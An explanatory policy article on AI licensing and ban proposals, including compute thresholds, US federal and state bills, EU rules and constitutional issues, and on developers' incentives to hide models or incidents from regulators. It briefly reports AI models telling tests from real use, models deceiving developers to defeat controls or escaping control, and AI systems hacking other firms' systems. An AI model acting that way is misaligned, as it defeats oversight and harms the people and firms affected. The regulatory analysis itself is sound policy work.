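# Licensing and banning powerful AI systems, and the incentives to hide them

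## What an AI licence covers and what can be hidden from it

AI licensing requires a company to get a government's permission before it builds, runs or releases an advanced AI system. Governments already license air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, as Anderljung and colleagues (2023) point out in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Stricter proposals would make it a crime to build or even possess certain AI systems. Most of the debate is about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time.

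Rules that license or ban powerful AI systems depend on information that developers have and governments mostly lack. Holding a licence takes time and money, and the authority may refuse to grant one, so some developers will have a reason to hide what they have, what it can do or what has gone wrong with it. Concealment means hiding an activity, an object, a capability or an incident from the authority entitled to know about it.

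### How developers build and run a model

In *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), the RAND policy analyst Gregory Smith divides frontier AI development into three stages: assembling hardware, training the model and deploying it. The hardware consists of AI chips, which are processors specialised for the arithmetic these systems need. A frontier developer uses thousands at once, wired together in a data centre. Some companies own their chips, and many rent computing power from firms such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon.

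A model starts as a huge set of random numbers and has no abilities. During training, computer chips process enormous amounts of data and adjust the numbers until the model can write software or pass a bar exam. The finished numbers, called the model weights, fit in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. After the main training run, developers usually train the model a little more on a smaller, specially chosen set of data, which is called fine-tuning.

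A developer can deploy a model in several ways. It can keep the weights on servers it controls and let customers use the model through a website. It can publish the weights, as Meta did with its Llama models, so that anyone can download and alter the open-weight model. Or it can use the model only inside the company, which requires no customers or public announcement.

Regulators measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes two. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, set a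 reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without pause, would take about 116 days to reach the American threshold.

At the end of 2024, around 20 models were above the European compute threshold and no known model was above the American one. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations during 2025, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of researchers.

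### Chips, training runs, weights and services

A rule can apply to the chips, the training run, the weights or the service that customers use, and this choice determines much of what an inspector could check.

Chips are the easiest to count. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the reasons: large-scale AI work needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, chips are physical objects that a supplier can withhold, and a few firms dominate several steps of chip production. According to the same paper, restricting access to data, algorithms or trained models is much harder.

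A developer can state the size of a training run in FLOP, and somebody could inspect the hardware while the run lasts. Afterwards, the evidence is largely in the developer's records. The size of the run is also an incomplete guide to what the model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, including more computing power when the model is in use, though larger initial runs still help.

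Weights are especially hard to control through a licence because anyone with access can copy them, and the copy works as well as the original. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA and gave researchers access to its weights on application. Anderljung and colleagues report that within a week users had posted the file on several websites in breach of Meta's terms. If an authority later revoked permission for such a model, it could not collect the copies. Controlling one file also does not stop a second developer from building something similar. Anderljung and colleagues estimate that others commonly reproduce or improve on a newly announced result within one to two years.

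Publishing a model's weights also makes it cheap for others to modify. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told senators in July 2023 that someone could take a public model and tune it for online trolling, for example, at a tiny fraction of the hundred million dollars that training costs. "I don't know how to fix this," he said (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-108*). As an immediate step, he suggested stopping the release of more large models, since very few companies could make them at the time.

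Services are the most visible of the four. A company that sells access to a model has to find customers and answer their requests from servers it owns or rents, and it can switch the model off if the authority withdraws permission. Outsiders have no comparable view of a model used internally.

### The ladder of control

Governments can choose among several strengths of rule. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

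| Step | What the developer or holder must do | When the state acts |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reporting | Nothing; it may disclose test results or seek certification | After harm, under general law |
| Registration | Tell the authority what it holds or does | When someone fails to report, or reports falsely |
| Licence to release or operate | Show that the model meets set standards, and wait for approval | Before the use that the licence covers, and later by withdrawing approval |
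| Licence to train | Show adequate security and risk plans before the run | Before training starts |
| Possession offence | Give up or destroy the thing, or never acquire it | On discovery, whatever the holder used it for |
| Outright ban | Stop the activity; no application is possible | On discovery of any attempt |

Anderljung and colleagues think voluntary schemes will probably not suffice for frontier models, though such schemes can build the expertise that later rules need. Executive Order 14110 went further by making reporting mandatory, but it did not require developers to wait for the government's consent. According to LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum written while it was in force, the order directed the Commerce Department to require reports on training, on who owned and possessed the weights, and on the results of adversarial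 safety tests.

A government can add binding safety standards to registration, but it can fine those who fall short only after the fact. With a licence, it decides beforehand whether to allow the activity. A scheme's name is a poor guide to which kind it is. The US Federal Select Agent Program requires most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens or toxins to "register", but it also imposes security assessments, handling rules and inspections, so it is closer in substance to a licence.

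The licence to release resembles drug approval, where a company may sell only what has passed testing. Anderljung and colleagues give several reasons why this licence may not be enough. Thieves can steal a model before release. Companies use models internally and try them out on small groups, so development and deployment are hard to separate. Some models may never be meant for wide release, because their owners want only the inventions they help to produce. A licence to train would cover these cases, and it has some precedent, since American law requires a special certificate for experimental aircraft.

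The licences can also go to different companies. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need one for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers.

Anderljung and colleagues support licensing only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate. They warn that a poorly targeted licensing system could burden safety research and strengthen the largest firms, and that an agency without enough expertise could come to serve the industry it regulates.

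A licence applicant tells the state about a project because they want the licence. A possession offence gives the holder no such reason to come forward, unless the law offers an amnesty, and an outright ban leaves no licence to apply for. Under these stricter rules, the authority has to find nearly everything itself.

### Kinds of concealment

The simplest form of concealment is to hide the activity itself. A developer trains a model without the licence it needs, an operator leaves a data centre off the register, or a holder keeps weights it was legally required to destroy.

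A developer can also declare a model but understate what it can do, which is difficult to prove because an honest error looks much the same from outside. Smith wrote in 2024 that the science of AI evaluation was still at an early stage. According to the U.S. Senate record, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told senators in 2023 that it was hard to find all of a system's bad behaviours without first deploying it broadly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that reliable testing before release has since become harder, and that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. A low score may therefore understate a model's ability even if nobody at the company intended it to.

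If a rule applies only to models with a demonstrated ability to help make weapons, a developer can avoid it without lying by never testing for that ability. A compute threshold closes part of this gap, since a developer can count its training computation whether or not it tests the model. Requiring developers to test for the ability closes more of it.

A company that expects a release licence to be slow or doubtful may avoid needing one by keeping its best model in-house and profiting from the work it does there. It may also move the training run, the hardware or the whole firm to a country without the rule. Later in a model's life, a company may fail to report that weights have leaked or that a system has caused harm. It may be the only party that knows, and it could lose its licence if it reports the incident.

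Several of these acts may be legal. Lawful avoidance means arranging one's affairs so that a rule does not apply, while evasion means breaking a rule that does apply, and usually hiding the breach. Whether an act is avoidance or evasion depends on the wording of the statute. A developer that uses a model only internally needs no permission under a rule that covers only release, but does need it under a rule that covers operation. Relocating is lawful if the old country's law applies only within its borders, though moving controlled chips or software may require an export licence. A developer may also lawfully stay below a compute threshold, but not by misreporting how much compute it used. Pistillo and Villalobos argue that developers could raise a model's capability in ways that existing thresholds count only in part or leave out, and they ask legislators to broaden what the thresholds count.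 Lawful avoidance can hide as much from a regulator trying to locate dangerous models as evasion does.

A company can keep its weights and methods from rivals for commercial or security reasons. This secrecy becomes concealment only when the company uses it to withhold something that the authority has a legal right to see. A licence might even require such secrecy. Smith, for example, proposes access controls and programmes against insider threats as licence conditions. Regulators also hold sensitive files, and Anderljung and colleagues advise them to collect only what they clearly need and to let few people see it.

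### The debate of 2023

The idea of licensing AI reached a wide public on 16 May 2023, when a US Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. According to the printed record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Senator Lindsey Graham said that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from a commission, and asked whether AI tools should need a licence too. Altman said yes, and proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can revoke the licence. He had future systems in mind and did not think the models of the day needed licensing.

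Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, wanted a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both men about a new agency. She wanted the law to regulate risky uses of AI, and would "potentially" accept licences, but only for some tools. Senator Mazie Hirono objected that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, which may make it hard to write a rule that separates the two uses.

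Altman also defended OpenAI's practice of releasing systems while they were still weak. He thought that building a very powerful system in secret and then suddenly releasing it would go badly. Graham doubted that any scheme would work without China. Marcus and Altman both supported an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

At the July hearing, Bengio asked for licences for people as well as organisations, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also supported licensing. Amodei asked that new models pass safety tests, some of them by outside experts, before any public release. He spoke of "testing and auditing", according to the U.S. Senate record, but a test that a model must pass before release has the same effect as a licence. *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts that Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had also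 called for a licensing regime in Senate testimony.

Two members of the subcommittee, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, turned the idea into an outline for legislation, which they announced on 8 September 2023 (Inside Privacy, 2023). The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (AGORA, 2023) would have required companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, companies would have had to run programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could have audited applicants.

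Senator Richard Blumenthal's office said he hoped to present a bill by the end of that year. A year later, AGORA still listed the framework as a proposal. Altman's emphasis had shifted by May 2025, when he praised American innovation in his latest Senate testimony, which Fortune (2025) described as "worlds away" from his earlier call for a licensing agency. The two senators persisted, and that September they introduced a bill for government evaluation of advanced systems, as Nextgov reported in *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

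## Licences to develop, operate or release advanced AI

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, is narrower than the licensing framework they had announced two years earlier. It would require a company to open a model to government testers before releasing it, but no official could refuse the model. Several proposals from 2026 would let the government stop a model, though they differ on who should hold that power and how much a company must reveal.

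### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

S. 2938 covers anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system for use in interstate or foreign commerce that is trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers are covered once they take steps to start the training run. They would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and give the department what it needs for the programme, which may include the code, the training data and the weights. Developers who did not comply could not deploy such a system, and publishing the weights counts as deployment. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum.

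Because the duty starts so early, the department could ask for the weights of a model that the developer plans to keep in-house. The ban on deployment does not apply to such a model, since the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody.

Developers would have reasons to dislike these requests. Their weights could be stolen from a second place, and the bill has no trade-secret clause of its own. The test results would also be used in a plan for permanent oversight, due within 360 days, in which the department must recommend licensing requirements and propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing. If AI that surpasses people at most tasks looked likely, the department would have to draw up options that include nationalisation. A company that cooperates fully may therefore strengthen the case for controls on itself. Chemical Facility Security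 News' *Review* (2025) called the duty to provide information, backed by a fine, a de facto regulatory scheme. The bill adds no funding, so the testers might have to rely heavily on what developers chose to show them.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a much longer bill. It keeps the 10^26 threshold but counts later fine-tuning and other substantial changes along with the original training run. The duties increase with the size of the company.

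Every developer above the threshold must publish a report when it deploys a new model, and must tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years, must also publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly outside audit, and send the department a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, must also give a government-licensed auditor access to unredacted records and systems. *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best*, a favourable reading from Policy Gradients, explains that the yearly audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, while the licensed auditor judges whether its precautions are good enough. The licensed auditor reports to the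 company and the department at the same time, at least every six months.

Large developers may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. This is a registration requirement worded like a licence. Developers need only list names, addresses, owners and contacts, and officials have no stated grounds for rejecting the statement. The penalty for operating without one is $10,000 a day, or about $3.65 million a year, which is small for a company that has spent $1 billion on AI. Breaches of the other reporting duties carry penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

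The Act licenses only the auditors. If an auditor finds a company's precautions inadequate, nobody can block the model on that ground alone. The Act also sets no fine for failing to follow an auditor's recommendation, although the department's rules could require some corrections.

The Secretary of Commerce may issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material chance that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as the model helping with a weapon or escaping its developer's control. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and can come without warning if the danger leaves no time. A final order lasts 90 days and requires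 a written finding, and each renewal requires a new one. Orders also cover altered versions of the suspended model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not escape an order by fine-tuning the model. The penalty for defying an order is up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully risks ten years in prison.

The size tiers leave a gap because a developer counts as large only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. A laboratory that spent $5 billion of its investors' money on a model for its own research and sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier. It would publish no deployment report because it deploys nothing, and it would owe no audit, disclosure statement or summary of internal use. It would still have to report critical incidents, and the Secretary could suspend its work, but the Secretary might not know the work existed.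 The bill's June predecessor, the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would not have covered this laboratory at all, because it applied only to developers with more than $50 million in yearly revenue.

Incident reporting is the most sensitive duty. A developer has 72 hours to report unauthorised access to its weights, loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of these four require no harm. The clock starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so a company that investigates less will have less to report. Its reports could become the basis for an emergency order. State attorneys general can opt in to receive the reports and can sue over violations. Access within the department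 is restricted, but the FRONTIER Act does not reduce penalties for developers that report their own violations. The June draft also counted any failure of a model's safety measures as an incident. The July bill dropped this, which spares companies from reporting many near misses.

The department may struggle to review the reports it does get. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the duties a new under secretary would have, including reviewing every developer's incident and risk reports, licensing auditors and defining what counts as a substantial change to a model.

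### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers that fall under the bill would have to check their models for serious dangers and make their safety plans public. They would also have to tell the Commerce Department about major incidents and let outside evaluators review them regularly. The draft follows a framework that Anthropic issued in June, which covered developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. A developer of such models with no revenue would therefore still be covered if its research budget exceeded $1 billion.

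The government could block a model's release or use only in narrow cases. The harm thresholds match those in the FRONTIER Act, but the risk must be imminent and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to block the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

This arrangement makes the state depend on evidence that the company mostly holds. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but the developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. They would have to register but would not need a licence. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the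 lowest price. If a company used a lenient evaluator, the department might have little evidence to show a judge. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could act on a preliminary determination and gather more proof while the provisional order was in force.

Bullock also called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading laboratories had done, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Hashim (2026) says in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft would arguably make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. The administration had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks that June. Part of Hashim's objection also applies to the FRONTIER Act, because its emergency orders would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the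 President, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

Within days, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal policy, said the company would reconsider the risk thresholds, clarify how the government could block models and propose safeguards against companies choosing the most lenient auditor, according to the Russian-language report *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, raised the opposite concern, saying that a lower threshold for counting as a frontier system could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups.

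On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that goes well beyond the leaked draft. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he wants mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses one internally, and government authority to block models that testing shows to be unsafe. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Outsiders could hardly verify that wait without people inside the company, because only the company would know when it had finished the model and how it was using it.

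### Charters for whole companies

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, released her National AI Charter framework on 1 October 2026, which would license AI companies themselves. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would have to approve any AI company valued at $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would grant charters to smaller ones. Every charter would need reapproval after ten years. High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before release, and inspectors could order the shutdown of a system already in use.

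The framework has no compute threshold and does not define "AI company", so it is not yet clear which businesses it would cover. A company would need approval for individual systems before releasing them, but the charter and the duty to prevent systemic risks would apply even if it released nothing.

Executives would sign quarterly safety and compliance certificates under penalty of perjury. This makes a named person liable for a false statement, and that person cannot treat a fine as a business expense. But a statement is perjury only if the person making it does not believe it, so an executive who is never told about a problem can sign in good faith, and may prefer not to be told. Jayapal also wants an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board, which would make it harder for executives to avoid hearing about problems. A damaging admission would also be riskier than under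 the other proposals, because the company could lose its charter as well as one product's approval.

### Reporting laws in the states and Europe

States have required less than a licence. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus across state and international rules that developers should write and publish safety frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires this of developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations, but it doesn't require them to get official approval for a model. They must report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Penalties reach $1 million per violation.

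New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois added a requirement for independent third-party audits. IAPP's *A view from DC* identifies this as the main difference from the other two states' laws and says that Obernolte and Trahan's June draft built on it. The FRONTIER Act would override much of all three laws, as Rep. Trahan's office acknowledges in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

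The European Union's threshold is ten times lower. Under the AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its general-purpose model passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that the model will pass that number, which can happen before training ends. Unless the company successfully argues that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, it must test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

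European law is weaker on internal use because the EU AI Act mainly governs models that companies place on the market. One of its recitals, which guide interpretation, excludes a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could read this as a reason to keep its best research model internal.

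| Text | Who is covered | Who can stop a model | Sanction | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Developers above 10^26 operations | No one, but release requires cooperation with testers | At least $1 million a day | Testing duty applies, release ban does not |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10^26, with more duties for bigger firms | Secretary of Commerce | Up to $10 million a day, or prison, for defying an order | Reports from large firms; orders can reach any frontier developer |
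| Anthropic's October draft | Largest developers | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Court order | Order could cover use as well as release |
| National AI Charter | "AI companies", undefined | Congress, a charter authority or inspectors | Perjury charges, civil penalties | Charter covers the whole company |
| California's law | Developers above 10^26, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | No one | Up to $1 million per violation | Risk summaries to the state |
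| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with more duties above 10^25 | European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Largely outside if purely internal |

### After the November 2026 elections

None of the four federal proposals had become law by the end of November 2026. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed the bill's referral to committee, on the day it was introduced, as the latest action. LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed the FRONTIER Act, now H.R. 9925, as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The act had gained 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Anthropic had not published a final version of its bill, and Jayapal had not turned her framework into a bill. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027,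 and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe releases, subject to challenge in court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In September, Semafor called it the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027, though the senators had not released a text.

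Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, which improves the prospects for AI regulation, but not necessarily for licensing. National Law Review notes that President Trump can veto bills until January 2029, that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and that Democrats disagree about licences and charters. It expects bipartisan bills such as the FRONTIER Act to fare better than partisan ones, and says Congress is now much less likely to override state laws. Senator Maria Cantwell, who may chair the Commerce Committee, wants audits before release and mandatory incident reports. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go further and prohibit some systems.

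### The dispute over licensing

Anderljung and colleagues proposed licences in 2023 as one option for the riskiest frontier models, reasoning that fines come too late if a single release can do irreversible harm. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor responded that year with *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that the cost of building a model of any given ability keeps falling, so a regulator would have to monitor a growing number of people able to train one. They also argued that licensing would concentrate AI in a few approved companies, and that a flaw in one widely used model would affect everyone who relied on it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they added that malicious actors can ignore licensing rules. They would focus instead on protecting the likely targets of attacks, for example through better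 computer security.

Supporters of licensing can accept most of this and still want licences for frontier AI. The first developer to reach a dangerous ability will probably have spent a lot of money, even if later developers spend little. Anderljung and colleagues estimate that others catch up in one to two years, so a licence might give roughly that long to prepare those defences. This argument is weaker if the first developer publishes its weights or has them stolen, and it doesn't apply to developers in countries that don't require a licence.

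*An FDA for AI?* (2024) examines whether governments could test AI models as they test medicines. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the Food and Drug Administration, wrote it with Carson Ezell. They describe approval regulation as required experiments combined with a licence that depends on the results. This approach fits AI badly in several ways. A drug is a defined product, while developers and customers keep altering a model and connecting it to other software. Drug trials look for harms that doctors roughly know how to measure, but nobody can yet list AI's harms with confidence, let alone estimate their probabilities. AI risks can also spread from one user to others, and many companies contribute to the final product.

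Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, but they recommend first learning from lighter forms of regulation and improving the tests. The drug comparison also supports licensing in one respect. A manufacturer must produce evidence of safety before it can sell a drug, so it has an incentive to disclose that evidence rather than conceal it. A company that can earn its returns by using its AI internally does not face that pressure. Requiring evidence also does not guarantee that the evidence is honest, since the applicant runs or pays for most of the tests.

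In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, propose regulating companies instead of models. They suggest triggers such as a company's total spending on AI research and development. They argue that training compute is becoming a worse guide to a model's abilities, and that many of the risks lie in how a company works, including how it secures its secrets, what it runs internally and who checks its decisions. Their approach removes the incentive to keep a model just below a compute threshold, and it spares small firms. But it can miss a small company that obtains a powerful model cheaply, for example by modifying someone else's. A company could also divide its spending among related firms, so the FRONTIER Act counts affiliates' spending together. The Act combines spending tests for companies with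 a compute threshold for models.

Another worry is that officials could abuse their power to grant licences. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports fears that the administration could refuse models whose answers it finds too "woke", or trade approvals for favours. An honest developer could then have a reason unrelated to safety for withholding information. The FRONTIER Act limits this danger by tying suspensions to death, injury and property damage. Jayapal's framework is more exposed to it because politicians would vote on each large company. Its defenders answer that such control is normal. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, compared AI companies with banks, drug makers and nuclear operators, which must already accept public conditions before they can open.

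### Constitutional limits in the United States

The First Amendment makes American courts suspicious of rules that require government permission to speak. Courts have not settled whether it protects AI models. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was speech and that the export licences then required for it were an unlawful prior restraint, but the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that code can be speech, but noted that the government may have more room to regulate what code does. Model weights are a harder case because people cannot read them. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a Florida federal judge declined, at an early stage of the case, to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

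If a court did treat releasing a model as speech, the legal test would depend largely on why the state wanted to stop the release. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, requires a censor to go to court promptly and prove that the speech is unprotected, with only a brief restraint in the meantime. Permit rules that don't depend on content face a looser test, but they still need clear standards to guide officials. Anthropic's draft would be the easiest to defend under *Freedman*, because a judge decides before the state can stop the model. The FRONTIER Act is riskier because it bars most court challenges until a provisional order becomes final, although it exempts constitutional claims. A vote in Congress on each company's charter, without fixed criteria, would be the hardest to defend.

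Free-speech objections should be weaker against rules on training or internal use than against rules on release, since a company that runs a model on its own servers is not addressing the public. They are strongest against rules on publishing open weights. The law may therefore leave more room to control training and internal use, which are the hardest activities for outsiders to observe.

Reporting duties raise a separate question because the First Amendment also limits compelled speech. Courts readily accept requirements to disclose plain facts about a product but are warier of requirements to state opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), for example, a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A duty to report the theft of a model's weights confidentially would probably be easier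 to defend in court than a duty to publish a view on whether the model could cause a catastrophe.

Due process normally entitles a company to notice and a hearing before the state takes something valuable. Emergencies are an exception, and in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) the Supreme Court allowed inspectors to halt dangerous mining at once, with a prompt hearing afterwards. The FRONTIER Act follows this pattern. A company has ten days to ask for a hearing, the Secretary must decide within 30 more days, and the Secretary carries the burden of proof. Due process also requires rules clear enough to follow, so Jayapal would have to define "AI company" before a company could be punished for lacking a charter.

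Companies cannot refuse to report on the ground that the report would incriminate them, since the Fifth Amendment's privilege against self-incrimination protects only individuals. Courts have upheld many compulsory regulatory reports, but an executive who has to swear personally to a quarterly safety certificate might still be able to claim the privilege if they knew of a crime, which is when the certificate matters most.

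## Bans on building or possessing AI systems

Under a ban, unlike a licensing system, the authority cannot grant permission. If possession is also a crime, a company that declares a prohibited model admits to a crime, unless the law gives it a safe way to surrender the model or make it lawful. Legislators can provide one through, for example, an amnesty or an exemption for models made before the ban.

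A possession offence can also cover models trained before the law passed, which a ban on building cannot. The US Constitution forbids Congress to punish a developer for training a model that was legal to train at the time, but Congress could still make it a crime to keep the weights after a certain date. Courts also generally treat possession as a continuing offence, so the time limit for prosecution does not start to run until possession ends. A developer therefore could not avoid prosecution by hiding a prohibited model for a few years.

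The holder may also get nothing for giving the model up. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court upheld a state ban on making alcohol and held that the state did not have to compensate a brewery owner whose property was worth far less as a result. Congress could choose to pay for destroyed models, which would weaken the motive to hide them, but this could be expensive because a frontier model can be worth a lot.

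### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause other advanced AI development and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill is still in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

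The sponsors base their case partly on the industry's conduct. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites recent incidents in which AI from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta hacked into other companies' systems. It also says all three companies had promised to stop or pause development if their technology outpaced their safeguards, and presents the bill as a way to hold them to that promise.

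The definition of superintelligence changed while the bill was being prepared. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, included any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed those of humans across a broad range of tasks, as well as systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The announcement of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. It does not mention systems that could be modified to reach that level.

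Under the earlier wording, a company could have broken the law without doing anything. How easily someone can modify a model depends partly on techniques that other people invent after the model is finished, so a stranger could have put the company in violation by publishing a better method of fine-tuning.

The bill as introduced creates a similar problem elsewhere. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), it also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics, and a system with any one of them is banned. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar,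 Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions.

The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying such a system. Deployment includes use inside the company, which several of the licensing proposals do not cover. The sponsors' announcement mentions only developing and deploying superintelligence and leaves out the possession offence.

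Commentators disagree about how many existing models the bill would cover. Reason points out that the sponsors say today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI, and the bill lists both traits. On that description, the bill would outlaw models that frontier developers already have. Tom's Guide says the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, and Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems. These accounts are compatible if the ban covers only the strongest models, but a developer whose model is close to the threshold would need to know where the threshold is.

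Evidence on the first trait already exists for one company. According to Reason, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating it is debatable. But under the bill, a company that let outsiders make and publish such an estimate could be supplying evidence against itself, so companies would have less reason to invite evaluators in.

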